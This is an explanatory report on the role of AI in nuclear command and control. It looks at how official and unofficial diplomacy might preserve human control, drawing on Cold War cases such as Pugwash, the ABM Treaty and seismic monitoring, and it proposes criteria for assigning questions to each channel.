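# Official and expert talks on AI and nuclear weapons: how diplomats and unofficial experts share the work of preserving human control

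## How nuclear command works, where AI enters it, and who talks to whom

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures and systems that warn a government of attack, support the decision to use nuclear weapons and carry out the order. Militaries have automated parts of this work since the Cold War. The United States is now replacing much of its system and expects artificial intelligence (AI) to play a large part in the new one. Analysts expect other nuclear-armed states to do the same.

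Governments and independent experts have responded by talking to each other about how to preserve human control, the principle that people, not machines, decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Some of these talks are held by officials, who can commit their governments, and others by scholars, scientists and retired officers, who cannot. The issues either group could usefully settle depend on how nuclear decisions are made, and the American process is the best documented.

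### From warning to launch

US doctrine distinguishes nuclear command and control (NC2), the president's authority to direct nuclear operations through an established chain of command, from NC3, which is everything that makes this direction possible. NC3 includes radars, satellites, command posts, radio links, written procedures and the staff who work them. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) calls NC2 the ways and NC3 the means. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, complains that writers conflate the two terms. The distinction matters because a government could keep NC2 wholly in human hands while software took over much of NC3.

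The American system must ensure that a launch ordered by the president always goes ahead, even in the middle of a nuclear war, and that no weapon ever goes off by accident or without that order. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, describe this as the "always/never" requirement. The two demands conflict because a lock that stops an unauthorised launch might also stop an authorised one.

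The sequence begins with sensors. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile within minutes of liftoff, and ground radars then track it in mid-flight. A central warning system merges the data and assesses whether an attack is under way. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the system draws on two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar. This rule is called "dual phenomenology".

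If the assessment points to an attack, the president joins an emergency call with the defense secretary and the country's top military officers, who describe the threat and explain the options. The president alone decides. The Congressional Research Service, which does research for the US Congress, describes the remaining steps. The president picks from prepared war plans in a briefcase that a military aide keeps nearby, or asks for an alternative if there is time. The president then confirms his or her identity with codes from a personal card and sends the order to the Pentagon and to Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the military command responsible for nuclear forces. STRATCOM passes it to the crews of missiles, submarines and bombers. Neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order. Officers who doubt its legality are more likely to seek changes to it than to refuse it.

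All of this may have to happen within minutes. A missile from Russian territory takes around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast might take half that. Some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information, review the options and choose.

The time pressure is greatest under launch on warning, a posture that allows nuclear retaliation after an attack is detected but before it lands. Critics point out that the United States received several false warnings during the Cold War, and that a prompt response to any of them would have started a nuclear war. Defenders reply that a president can always choose to wait, and would be unlikely to read ambiguous data as an all-out attack. That defence assumes the president can still tell that the data are ambiguous by the time they arrive. The danger also depends on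 a country's forces, because leaders are tempted to launch missiles in fixed silos before they are destroyed, whereas submarines at sea can survive an attack and retaliate later. In a slowly worsening conventional war, leaders might have days or weeks to deliberate over using nuclear weapons.

Nuclear command systems vary by country. Russia, like the United States, has a vast system that dates from the Cold War and is under a single decision-maker. China's is simpler and newer. India and Pakistan place authority in councils under their prime ministers. The term NC3 also varies in meaning, and in China it refers mainly to software and applications for command systems.

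### Three areas of AI use

Most discussion of AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) concerns strategic warning, decision support and adaptive targeting. These three categories appear in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025), a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, and in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

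Strategic warning is the detection and assessment of a possible attack. Machine learning software, which finds patterns in data instead of following rules a programmer wrote, could combine satellite, radar and intelligence feeds faster than human analysts. It could also screen out false alarms and help tell warheads from decoys. If it worked, leaders might have a few more minutes to think.

Decision-support systems gather, filter or analyse information, or suggest options, for the people who decide. Existing software calculates where and when an incoming missile will arrive, and checks its track against intelligence databases to assess whether the alert is genuine. AI could also recommend responses and simulate their consequences.

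Adaptive targeting means revising the list of targets as new intelligence arrives. Traditional strike planning relied on fixed flight profiles and options prepared well in advance. AI tools could generate and rank alternatives continuously, with officers reviewing each change before anyone acts on it. Saltini and colleagues expect adaptive targeting to be a secondary use of AI, behind warning and decision support.

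The three affect one another. A false track that passes the warning stage can shape the president's options and then the target list, so an error in one piece of software can spread well beyond it. Many other uses of AI carry little risk. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, mentions software that predicts when missile parts will fail and the auto-complete that staff use when typing reports.

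It is hard to establish how much of this exists today. The United States publishes the names, purposes and budgets of its warning satellites and command aircraft. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that sustaining and modernising NC3 will cost $154 billion from 2025 to 2034. Commanders also speak about AI in general terms. In March 2025, General Anthony Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, described it as central to modernisation and said that human judgement would remain the final authority. The details are secret, and no one has publicly shown how any state uses AI for a specific task in nuclear command. The other nuclear powers disclose less than the United States does.

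Experts fill the gap with inference, and they disagree. Saltini and colleagues judged it highly likely that the integration of cutting-edge AI had already begun, citing among other things the work of OpenAI and Anthropic with American nuclear weapons laboratories. Shanahan, writing two months later, saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state even intended to put AI directly into NC3 or into formal decision procedures. The laboratory partnerships are weak evidence because those laboratories do research and do not run the command network. Part of the disagreement is probably over what counts as AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025) describes automation and AI together as having been integral to nuclear operations for decades, which includes much older technology than the machine learning that worries most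 people now.

### Why delegating the launch is the easier case

The popular fear is that an algorithm will launch nuclear weapons by itself. Researchers at Perry World House, a global affairs centre at the University of Pennsylvania, note that governments have found this scenario relatively easy to disavow, although they have not formally committed to renouncing it. No one has seriously proposed handing the launch decision to a computer, and leaders have little to gain from surrendering a power they guard closely. A promise to keep the decision in human hands is also simple to state, because it concerns a single decision by an identifiable person. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 on the need for human control over this decision.

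AI that shapes what the leader sees is much harder to deal with. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* describes a fully automated chain from raw sensor data to a high-confidence recommendation to the head of state. The leader still makes the decision, so this would literally satisfy a promise of human control, but the leader has only the machine's conclusion to go on. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes this worse, and a ten-minute deadline leaves little time to resist it.

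A Soviet false alarm shows what could be lost if software combined warning data before an officer saw it. On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a command centre for Oko, the Soviet Union's partially automated satellite warning system, when it reported that American intercontinental missiles were on their way. Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false, because five missiles seemed far too few for a first strike and ground radar had not confirmed them. He was right, and Oko had malfunctioned. Su and colleagues rightly cite the incident as a warning about immature and poorly tested systems, but Petrov's reasoning matters as much as the fault. He compared the satellite report with information from other sources and with his own idea of how a nuclear war would begin. Had software already merged the feeds into a single high-confidence warning, he might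 never have seen the mismatch that made him doubt it. Good software might equally have given proper weight to the lack of radar confirmation and raised no alarm, and a single case cannot show which outcome is more likely.

It will also be hard to answer the question by testing, because machine learning needs many examples and there have been very few nuclear crises to learn from. Designers can simulate more, but the simulations will reflect their own assumptions about how an attack would look.

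The problem also extends beyond NC3. Many of its satellites, networks and command posts also serve conventional forces, and intelligence agencies use AI for work that isn't labelled nuclear. Shanahan worries that an analyst's summary, written with a language model for some other purpose, could end up in a nuclear assessment without anyone at the top knowing. He wants US security leaders to require explicit disclosure whenever generative AI contributes to assessments behind nuclear options. He also regards a ban on automated launch as the easy part, and the public evidence supports him. States have yet to agree how far back along the chain human control should reach.

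### Official and unofficial talks

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part and in what capacity. The American diplomat Joseph Montville introduced the phrase "track two diplomacy" in a 1981 *Foreign Policy* article written with the psychiatrist William Davidson. He used it to describe unofficial contact between members of hostile groups or nations. Official diplomacy became known as track one, and practitioners later added "track 1.5" for meetings that mix the two.

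- **Track 1** talks take place between officials who speak for their governments and can commit them. They can deliver a joint statement, a treaty or a working hotline.
- **Track 2** talks are unofficial and bring together experts, former officials or scientists who cannot commit any government. They can deliver ideas, shared definitions and a franker account of each side's worries than officials usually give.
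- **Track 1.5** talks are unofficial too, but serving officials attend in a private capacity. They can put a proposal in front of people in office before any government has to take a position on it.

### Nuclear diplomacy in late 2026

Official nuclear diplomacy is in poor condition. New START, the 2010 treaty that reduced American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. The two countries' regular talks on strategic stability had already ended in 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The United States wants China included in any new deal, but China has long answered that its arsenal is much smaller. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads, compared with more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia.

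Wider forums have done no better. In May the five-yearly review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) ended without consensus, even though its chair had cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles. The NPT recognises five nuclear-weapon states (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), called the P5. The United States has proposed that the P5 notify one another of ballistic missile launches and set up a channel for nuclear crises. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that the P5 have not agreed to these proposals. In July China tested a submarine-launched missile, reportedly after giving the United States little notice.

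The one recent advance in talks between leaders is slight. On 19 November Donald Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen, repeated that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that they set no date for it and announced no arms control talks.

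Diplomacy on AI has gone somewhat better. The United States and China began an official AI dialogue in 2026, and The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports plans for a direct line to warn of serious AI incidents. The Perry World House researchers think nuclear risk reduction could benefit from this momentum, and that agreement may be easier to reach where AI and nuclear weapons overlap than in other parts of either field. They are launching a project based on this idea but have not yet tested it. However, two years after Biden and Xi made their statement, the Congressional Research Service still finds it unclear whether either country has taken any steps to implement it.

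## What Cold War talks between officials and scientists achieved

American and Soviet scientists talked to each other about nuclear weapons for most of the Cold War, including in years when their governments hardly did. Some took part as official delegates and others as private citizens. In 1986, a group of Americans set up instruments near a Soviet nuclear test site. Four cases between 1958 and 1989 show what these contacts contributed and why historians still disagree about how much they changed policy.

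### Scientists as government delegates

By the end of 1957, fallout from nuclear tests had alarmed people around the world, and the Soviet Union proposed that the three nuclear powers stop testing for two or three years. President Eisenhower first wanted to know whether anyone could detect a violation. A panel under the physicist Hans Bethe concluded in early 1958 that monitors could police a test ban and that the ban would benefit the United States. In April Eisenhower suggested technical talks, and Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev accepted.

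Scientists from both blocs met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958 as the Conference of Experts. They agreed on a worldwide network of about 180 monitoring posts and on-site inspections of any suspicious event. William Sweet recounts the talks in a sidebar to *Arms Control Physics* (1989), an article by von Hippel, a Princeton physicist who took part in later exchanges. The experts succeeded largely because their governments had asked them a narrow physics question about how well instruments can distinguish an explosion from an earthquake. The answer did not depend on ideology, and each side could check the other's calculations.

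The agreement did not last. Diplomats began negotiating a treaty at the end of October, and the American delegation soon presented new evidence that the network might need to be larger. It also asked whether a country could muffle a secret test by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Soviet scientists had worked under tight political supervision from the start, and Soviet officials could not believe that the United States would change its position on scientific grounds alone. The talks broke down in May 1960, after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 did not ban underground tests, so it needed no monitoring stations on anyone's territory.

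Sweet quotes James Killian, Eisenhower's science adviser, who remembered political officials hoping that scientists would settle the whole controversy and spare them the harder judgements. Sweet also quotes the political scientist Robert Gilpin, who thought it was a mistake to suppose that technical and political questions could be separated, and to ask inexperienced private citizens to negotiate the first part of a treaty. Gilpin's criticism is fair, but it applies more to the governments than to the experts. Although the experts answered the question they were given, neither government had decided how much uncertainty it would accept, and seismologists could not make that decision for them.

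A second Geneva conference, on preventing surprise attack, opened on 10 November 1958 and broke up on 18 December without a joint report. Five states from each bloc took part. The Western delegates, under the former Pentagon official William Foster, brought technical studies of how observers might watch missiles, aircraft and troops. The Soviet delegates, under a deputy foreign minister, wanted to discuss cutting foreign forces in Europe and keeping nuclear weapons out of Germany. The two sides never agreed on an agenda. Unlike an explosion, which is a physical event, a "surprise attack" could not be defined without implying a view about whose forces were the threat. Each side would therefore have had to accept the other's account of the danger before the technical work could start.

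Scientists were still discussing surprise attack in 1963, when a working group at the Pugwash conferences, unofficial meetings of scientists that had begun in 1957, considered the risk of one in Central Europe. Pugwash (1963) reported two proposals and argued that reassurance against surprise attack could allow both alliances to reduce their forces. The failure in Geneva also gave some Americans experience they used later. Foster went on to run the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Jerome Wiesner, an engineer who had been staff director of the American delegation, became President Kennedy's science adviser.

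### A lock worth sharing

In May 1962 Wiesner sent Kennedy a memorandum about American nuclear weapons in Europe. The United States had placed thousands of them there, some for use by allied forces. Members of Congress who toured the bases in 1960 had found bombs on allied aircraft with little more than an American sentry to prevent their use.

Engineers at the American weapons laboratories had a remedy, the permissive action link (PAL), a coded lock built into the weapon. It prevents arming until someone enters the right code, which a higher authority holds until it decides to release the weapon. A thief, an ally or an American officer acting alone therefore cannot use a weapon in their possession. Later models also disabled the weapon after repeated wrong entries.

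Kennedy accepted the advice. In the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (6 June 1962), he committed the government to buying the devices for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, including those held by American troops. The military worried that crews might never receive the code if communications failed, and for this reason the US Navy left PALs off its submarine missiles for decades.

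Washington then told the Soviet Union about the locks. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described them in a speech at an arms control symposium at the University of Michigan. He hoped that the Soviets would take similar steps. Because he was a serving official speaking at an academic event, Moscow could take the speech seriously without having to reply.

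If a Soviet officer fired a missile without orders, it would land on the United States or its allies, and Washington might not be able to tell it from a deliberate attack. Better Soviet locks therefore made Americans safer without helping the Soviet Union win a war. McNaughton could also explain the principle behind the locks without revealing the codes or the engineering, so the disclosure carried little risk.

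The Soviet Union later built its own use controls. There is no good public evidence that the American disclosure prompted this, and Soviet leaders had their own reasons to control their weapons tightly. The case shows that a government can share a safeguard with a rival without negotiating anything, but it is much weaker evidence that sharing leads the rival to adopt the safeguard.

### Missile defence, from Udaipur to the ABM Treaty

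The best-known claim about what unofficial talks achieved concerns anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), which are meant to shoot down incoming warheads. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union was building an ABM system around Moscow. Most people, and nearly all Soviet officials, thought that defending a city was plainly good.

Several American scientists had come to think otherwise, for two reasons. First, a country facing a defence would build enough extra warheads to overwhelm it, which was cheaper than building the defence, so both sides would end up with more weapons and no more protection. Second, if both countries had defences, each would be under pressure to fire first in a crisis. A defence that could not stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles that survived a first strike, so whichever country fired first would have an advantage, and each would know that the other had the same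 incentive.

The Americans put this case to Soviet colleagues at the Pugwash conferences, named after the Canadian village where the first one met in 1957. A manifesto against nuclear war by Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein inspired that meeting, and the businessman Cyrus Eaton paid for it. At the conference in Udaipur, India, in January 1964, Jack Ruina, a former head of the Pentagon's research agency, argued for banning missile defences. The Soviet participants rejected the idea. Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, later said they had not even thought it necessary to analyse it.

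Large conferences were poor places to change minds, and *Communicators in the Cold War*, a study of these exchanges, concludes that the scientists needed smaller, more effective forums to have political influence. They had been planning such a forum since a Pugwash meeting in Moscow in 1960. The Harvard biochemist Paul Doty led the American side, the Ford Foundation paid, and Millionshchikov secured the Soviet Academy's cooperation. *RG XXI-B*, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' guide to the project's archive, records that the Soviet-American group first met in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in June 1964. The talks were off the record and lasted about two weeks, and missile defence was on the agenda.

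The head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation seems to have gone from deeply sceptical in January 1964 to more sympathetic by the end of the year, according to Matthew Evangelista, a political scientist who has studied the Soviet side of these contacts. This finding rests on the recollections of two Americans who had been trying to persuade the delegation head, but Rani accepts it in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, a review of Evangelista's evidence on the Effective Altruism Forum.

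American officials were making the same argument, so Moscow did not depend on scientists to hear it. On 16 January 1964, before the Udaipur conference, Foster had lunch with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, and suggested that both countries forgo a large ABM system, which Foster expected to cost at least $15 billion to $20 billion. PIR Center's *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* (2021) quotes Dobrynin's recollection of the conversation.

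The official approach reached the two countries' leaders in June 1967, when President Lyndon Johnson met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at Glassboro, New Jersey. Over lunch on 23 June, Johnson had his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, explain the problem of missile defences. *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Read)* summarises the exchange. Kosygin replied that offensive weapons were the root of the trouble, and asked what mankind would gain if the two countries gave up defences but kept building missiles. McNamara said that he wanted to limit both. Kosygin was not reassured, and was still indignant about a speech in which McNamara had pointed out that offence was cheaper than defence. Two days later he again refused to discuss what the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records as "defensive systems only", and said that the wars in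 Vietnam and the Middle East had to come first.

That summer a Soviet diplomat privately explained the difficulty to an American official. He thought McNamara should have spoken to Kosygin alone rather than in front of a large audience. He added that diplomats struggled to argue the subject in Moscow because opponents of an agreement could raise technical arguments that he could not dispute. Scientists of Millionshchikov's rank were able to answer such arguments.

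In the autumn Millionshchikov invited Doty's group to Moscow, and the Americans heard that Kosygin had approved the invitation. Staff at the National Security Council (1967) saw it as a sign of interest but suspected a "fishing expedition" before official talks. On 5 December the travellers met officials from the State Department and the arms control agency. According to *Notes from Washington Meeting* (1967), most of the Soviet specialists consulted thought the best result would be to bring the Soviet government to official talks.

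The meeting took place on 28–30 December 1967. The Americans included Doty, Wiesner, Ruina and Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor. Several Soviet observers sat in the back row and said nothing, and Rani notes that some of them were government officials. Their presence made the meeting closer to what is now called track 1.5 than to track 2.

The American minutes in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *U.S.-Soviet Discussions* do not show the Soviet participants changing their minds. George Rathjens, an American weapons analyst, said that the United States was fitting several warheads to each missile because of Soviet defences. The Soviet engineer Anatoly Blagonravov conceded that defences might affect the number of missiles, but he doubted that they drove improvements in quality, which he expected to continue anyway. The participants spent almost all of the second day on Vietnam.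 When Doty asked whether the Soviet Union would stop expanding its forces if the United States stayed at about 2,200 delivery vehicles, Millionshchikov answered with general remarks about confidence.

Several Soviet participants remarked with pleasure that the Americans, who had wanted to discuss only defences in 1964, now accepted that offence and defence belonged together. Kosygin had taken this position at Glassboro, and McNamara had already accepted it there. Each side evidently influenced the other, and some of that influence began with the governments. Millionshchikov thought it too early to take the matter to his leaders. He said they would examine him like a student, and he did not yet have the answers.

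Moscow agreed to official talks in mid-1968, but the Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia that August delayed them by more than a year. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in November 1969. Kissinger, by then national security adviser, ran a private channel to Dobrynin alongside them, and Doty's group continued to meet during the negotiations. In May 1972 the two countries signed an interim agreement on offensive missiles and the ABM Treaty, which limited each country to two missile-defense sites. They lowered the limit to one site each in 1974, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

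### Measuring what governments would not

By the 1980s scientists could do more than argue. The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 and hoped the United States would follow. The Reagan administration refused, saying that nobody could verify a complete ban. Small underground explosions might be mistaken for earthquakes if all the sensors were outside the country, and the Soviet Union had never let foreigners install any inside.

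Von Hippel, who was involved throughout, describes how this changed. At a meeting in Copenhagen in September 1985, the physicist Evgeny Velikhov, a vice president of the Soviet Academy to whom Gorbachev listened, told him that the Soviet Union might let an outside group monitor its test site. Early in 1986, Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental organisation, wrote to the American and Soviet leaders to propose private seismic stations in both countries. The Soviet foreign ministry found the plan unacceptable, and Cochran was ready to give up. Jeremy Stone of the Federation of American Scientists suggested that he try the Academy instead, and its delegates welcomed the idea at a meeting in Virginia in March.

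A visit to Moscow in April showed how different the two routes were. Von Hippel went with a group of parliamentarians to see the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, who served tea and exchanged polite statements with them. They then went to Velikhov, who first asked whether they had any good ideas. By the end of that conversation, he and von Hippel had arranged a workshop for the following month. The workshop produced an agreement between the NRDC and the Academy to put seismic stations around the main test sites in both countries. Less than two months later, American seismologists were recording data in Kazakhstan, 100 kilometres from the Soviet site.

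The stations showed, before the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, that Moscow would accept monitoring on its own soil, though they did not bring about a test ban. Von Hippel, who is hardly a neutral judge, thinks this had more political effect than Gorbachev's moratorium. Opponents of a ban also thought the project mattered. Colonel Ed Nawrocki, who worked for the Pentagon official Richard Perle, said the administration had made verification its main public objection because it was so effective, and he thought the NRDC was trying to undermine that objection. In 1988 the two governments measured explosions at each other's test sites, and in 1990 they brought into force a treaty limiting the size of underground tests, with on-site monitoring. A treaty banning all tests followed in 1996 but has still not entered into force.

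The second experiment dealt with nuclear-armed cruise missiles on ships. The Soviet Union wanted to limit them and said inspectors could verify the limits. The United States, which was ahead in the technology, said verification was impossible, and the US Navy did not want Soviet inspectors aboard its ships. On 5 July 1989 the Soviet government let an NRDC team board the cruiser *Slava* in the Black Sea, off Yalta. The Americans placed a detector on a missile launcher, directly above a nuclear warhead, and measured the gamma rays that came through about eight centimetres of steel. Twenty minutes of readings clearly showed uranium and plutonium. A Soviet team detected neutrons from the warhead from a helicopter up to 70 metres away.

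Neither government had knowingly allowed outsiders so close to a warhead with such an instrument before. But the experiment was an easy test of verification, because the launcher stood unshielded above the deck and the Soviet hosts had pointed out which launcher held the warhead. Another Soviet team, on a vessel alongside, failed to detect the warhead. The Americans also learned more about the weapon's composition from the readings than they had expected, which is a serious drawback for any government that wants to prove it has a warhead without disclosing the design. The 1991 treaty on strategic arms did not cover these missiles, and the two countries dealt with them in separate political declarations.

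### Did the experts change policy?

In an influential 1992 article, Emanuel Adler, another political scientist, argued that nuclear arms control began as the theory of a small community of American scientists and strategists. They brought it into Kennedy's government, and it then spread to Moscow through negotiations and meetings such as Pugwash. In his account, the experts supplied the ideas and politicians chose among them for their own reasons.

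Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) puts more weight on the ties between scientists in the two countries and on how each government was structured. Few people in the Soviet system made important decisions, so outsiders' ideas rarely got a hearing, but an idea could quickly become policy once a leader accepted it. Outsiders in the United States got a hearing more easily but found it much harder to prevail over everyone who could object. The 1980s fit this account well. Velikhov's colleagues formed a committee that published a critique of Reagan's plan for missile defences in space. Von Hippel judges the critique's direct effect on the American debate negligible, but thinks it helped persuade Gorbachev to respond with cheap countermeasures rather than a Soviet copy of the system.

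The rival explanation, that leaders' interests and domestic politics deserve the credit, is strongest in the ABM case. A State Department history cites a CIA report of January 1964 that Khrushchev wanted to hold down military spending and put the money into farming. The system around Moscow also offered little protection. Unredacted's *Declassified SAC History Indicates Massive Nuclear Strikes Planned Against Soviet Anti-Missile Sites* (2017) quotes a White House aide who wrote in 1966 that a very small number of missiles with decoys could probably overwhelm it. After Washington decided in 1967 to build its own defences, Moscow had a more advanced American system to worry about. That system was unpopular in the United States, and the Senate approved it in 1969 only with the vice president's casting vote.

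Rani considers the two explanations about equally likely. If Soviet advisers had already concluded that missile defence would not work, leaders lost little by giving it up, and the scientists' arguments about stability were unnecessary. If the leaders were still optimistic about the technology, the desire for an agreement would probably not have been enough to make them give it up, and the scientists may have been decisive. Very little evidence survives of what anyone told Leonid Brezhnev, Khrushchev's successor. Rani nevertheless calls the case a "big win" for track 2, and a reader replied that this is hard to reconcile with even odds. The reader is right, because the evidence shows that the scientists plausibly contributed but not how much.

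In 1967 Kosygin refused an agreement that limited only missile defences. By the end of 1970 Soviet negotiators were proposing one, and the Americans insisted on including offensive missiles. This reversal strengthens the case that Soviet thinking changed. The scientists' arguments could explain the change, but so could a wish to stop the American system before it was built.

The participants' own accounts conflict, so they are of little help in judging what the talks achieved. Pugwash (1964) expressed "little doubt" that its discussions inspired a 1962 Soviet proposal to keep a minimum nuclear deterrent during disarmament. In Moscow three years later, the Soviet chemist Alexander Vinogradov complained that governments had not implemented a single Pugwash proposal. The Dartmouth Conference, which the American editor Norman Cousins founded in 1960, brought together writers, business leaders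 and former officials, and its influence is even harder to trace. Its 1971 meeting in Kiev covered trade, the environment and the United Nations. Its members came to know one another well over the decades, and some later helped start talks between the factions in Tajikistan's civil war, but no nuclear agreement depended on the conference in the way that people claim the ABM Treaty depended on Pugwash.

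The seismic project is the clearest case of experts making a difference, because its results were visible and don't have to be inferred from what a leader might have heard in private. The stations were in place within months because two groups of scientists agreed to build them, even though the US government did not want them and the Soviet foreign ministry had turned them down. The scientists still needed permission from Gorbachev, who wanted to show that a test ban was possible.

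### Conditions for success

In every case that led to an agreement, someone in power already needed what the experts could provide. Eisenhower needed to know whether a test ban was enforceable, and Gorbachev needed to show that his country would accept inspection. Good technical work did not change the minds of leaders who opposed an agreement. The Reagan administration, for example, kept testing nuclear weapons after it lost an argument about verification.

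Access mattered as much as expertise. Velikhov could reach Gorbachev when the foreign ministry had said no. Wiesner moved between government and unofficial talks for a decade, and Kissinger attended Doty's meeting in Moscow a little over a year before taking charge of American policy. The organisers could not have counted on Kissinger's appointment, but they had chosen people whom their governments were likely to consult. Access also brought supervision, but experts who only repeated official positions would have had little to offer. Doty told the Soviet side at the outset that he would distinguish his own views from the administration's. In 1988 Velikhov's committee came to a joint workshop with a paper that found no technical basis for Gorbachev's claim that his country could detect nuclear weapons on ships from a distance.

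These relationships took years to build and were easily interrupted. Eight years passed between the argument at Udaipur and the treaty, and in 1967 Doty regretted that the two sides had not kept in close contact for the previous three years. The Vietnam War was the main obstacle. The scientists could not avoid discussing it, but they could talk about it for a day and return to missiles the next morning, whereas Kosygin was using it as a reason not to start talks.

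Progress also depended on whether the subject suited the people discussing it. Scientists could agree on what a seismometer detects, but they made no progress on surprise attack while their governments disagreed about what the term covered. Human control of nuclear weapons is currently closer to surprise attack, because states have not agreed how much of the decision it includes. An equivalent of the *Slava* experiment is also hard to imagine, because a detector can find plutonium through steel but cannot show what role software plays in a command system. The PAL is a more encouraging precedent, because McNaughton needed neither a treaty nor an inspection to describe a safeguard he wanted the other side to have.

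## Deciding which questions go to officials and which to experts

Anyone planning talks on AI and nuclear weapons has to choose a channel for each question. A meeting suited to defining "autonomy" won't suit a promise between two presidents. After the first official US–China talks on AI, in May 2024, a Project Syndicate commentary argued that the subject was too broad for a single agreement. It recommended several targeted bargains and a mix of official and unofficial dialogues.

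### What each channel can do

Officials can commit their governments and find out how their own systems work. When American and Chinese scholars held informal nuclear talks in March 2024, the US State Department said such meetings could be "beneficial" but could not replace formal negotiations. According to The News International's *US, China hold first informal nuclear talks in 5 years, eyeing Taiwan*, the department's reason was that the Chinese government keeps these issues highly compartmentalised, so the talks need people who can speak with authority.

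Officials also work under instructions, and their governments link one dispute to another. Kimmel, a former US diplomat, recalls that China suspended military, law enforcement and climate talks after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022. Trade disputes can have a similar effect. Non-nuclear issues often hold up nuclear negotiations, according to Peach's (2026) report on a July 2025 track 2 meeting in Shanghai, *Opportunities and Challenges for U.S.-China Nuclear Arms Control and Risk Reduction*.

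Experts have more room than officials to explore and to admit doubt. The best evidence comes from a track 1.5 dialogue on nuclear weapons between American and Chinese participants, held from 2004 to 2019. *On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China* (Santoro and Gromoll, 2020) describes how the Chinese participants came to the early meetings with prepared talking points but were openly disagreeing with one another by the late 2000s. Through this openness, the Americans learned in 2008 that Beijing was reviewing its policy of never using nuclear weapons first (Roberts, *Taking Stock*, 2020).

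But experts cannot commit their governments, and they may not know the systems they are discussing. The Arms Control Association's *Underlying Challenges and Near-Term Opportunities for Engaging China* describes many Chinese nuclear experts as puzzled by the reasons for their own country's build-up. When the Americans in the track 1.5 dialogue asked how China would command its missile submarines, they learned little of substance. They would probably learn just as little by asking about software inside the command system.

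### Five tests

1. **Does the question need a commitment?** If so, officials have to finish the work, whoever starts it. Even a short sentence can take them a long time. The statement by Biden and Xi on human control took more than a year to negotiate, according to Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*. Sullivan was Biden's national security adviser.

2. **Does the answer depend on classified facts?** Outsiders can only guess at these, which favours officials. But officials may have good reasons not to tell a rival. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, quotes Jeannette Chu, a former US export control attaché in Beijing, who argued that talks on AI help Washington to understand China's vulnerabilities and even how to exploit them. Chinese officials can draw the same conclusion.

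3. **Is the concept still unsettled?** Experts should then go first. The track 1.5 participants needed four to five years to reach a common understanding of basic terms. "Deterrence", for example, suggested blackmail to the Chinese, who were alarmed when Americans spoke of strengthening it.

4. **Would an official proposal look like a concession?** Experts can raise the idea without giving anything away. American participants, some of them very senior, readily told the Chinese that each country was vulnerable to the other's nuclear weapons. They added that no president could say so to Congress or to allies who rely on American protection.

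5. **Must the talks survive a political break?** Track 2 is the safest choice here. The track 1.5 dialogue outlasted several rows over arms sales to Taiwan, but in 2018 China postponed the Beijing meeting, citing American sanctions on a Chinese military department. The following year no officers from China's missile force came to the meeting in Hawaii. Scholars from both countries still met in Beijing that autumn, and a dialogue between scientists that began in 1988 was still running in 2020. The presence of serving officials makes a meeting more useful, but also easier for a government to stop.

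Many questions meet some of the tests for official talks and some of the tests for expert talks. A limit on AI in early warning, for instance, would need a government commitment, but the concept is unsettled and proposing a limit could look like a concession. Experts can start on such a question if the organisers decide in advance when officials should take over.

### Allocating eight questions

The table applies the tests to eight questions about AI in nuclear command. No government has adopted such a list, and some of the choices are debatable.

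| Question | Where to start | Why | When to change channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| What do the main terms mean? (glossary) | Track 2 | The concepts are unsettled and nobody has to commit | To track 1 when negotiators want to use a term in a joint text |
| Where could software influence a nuclear decision? (map of the decision chain) | Track 2, with retired officers | Public sources are enough for a generic map | To track 1.5 when a full draft exists and needs comments from people in office |
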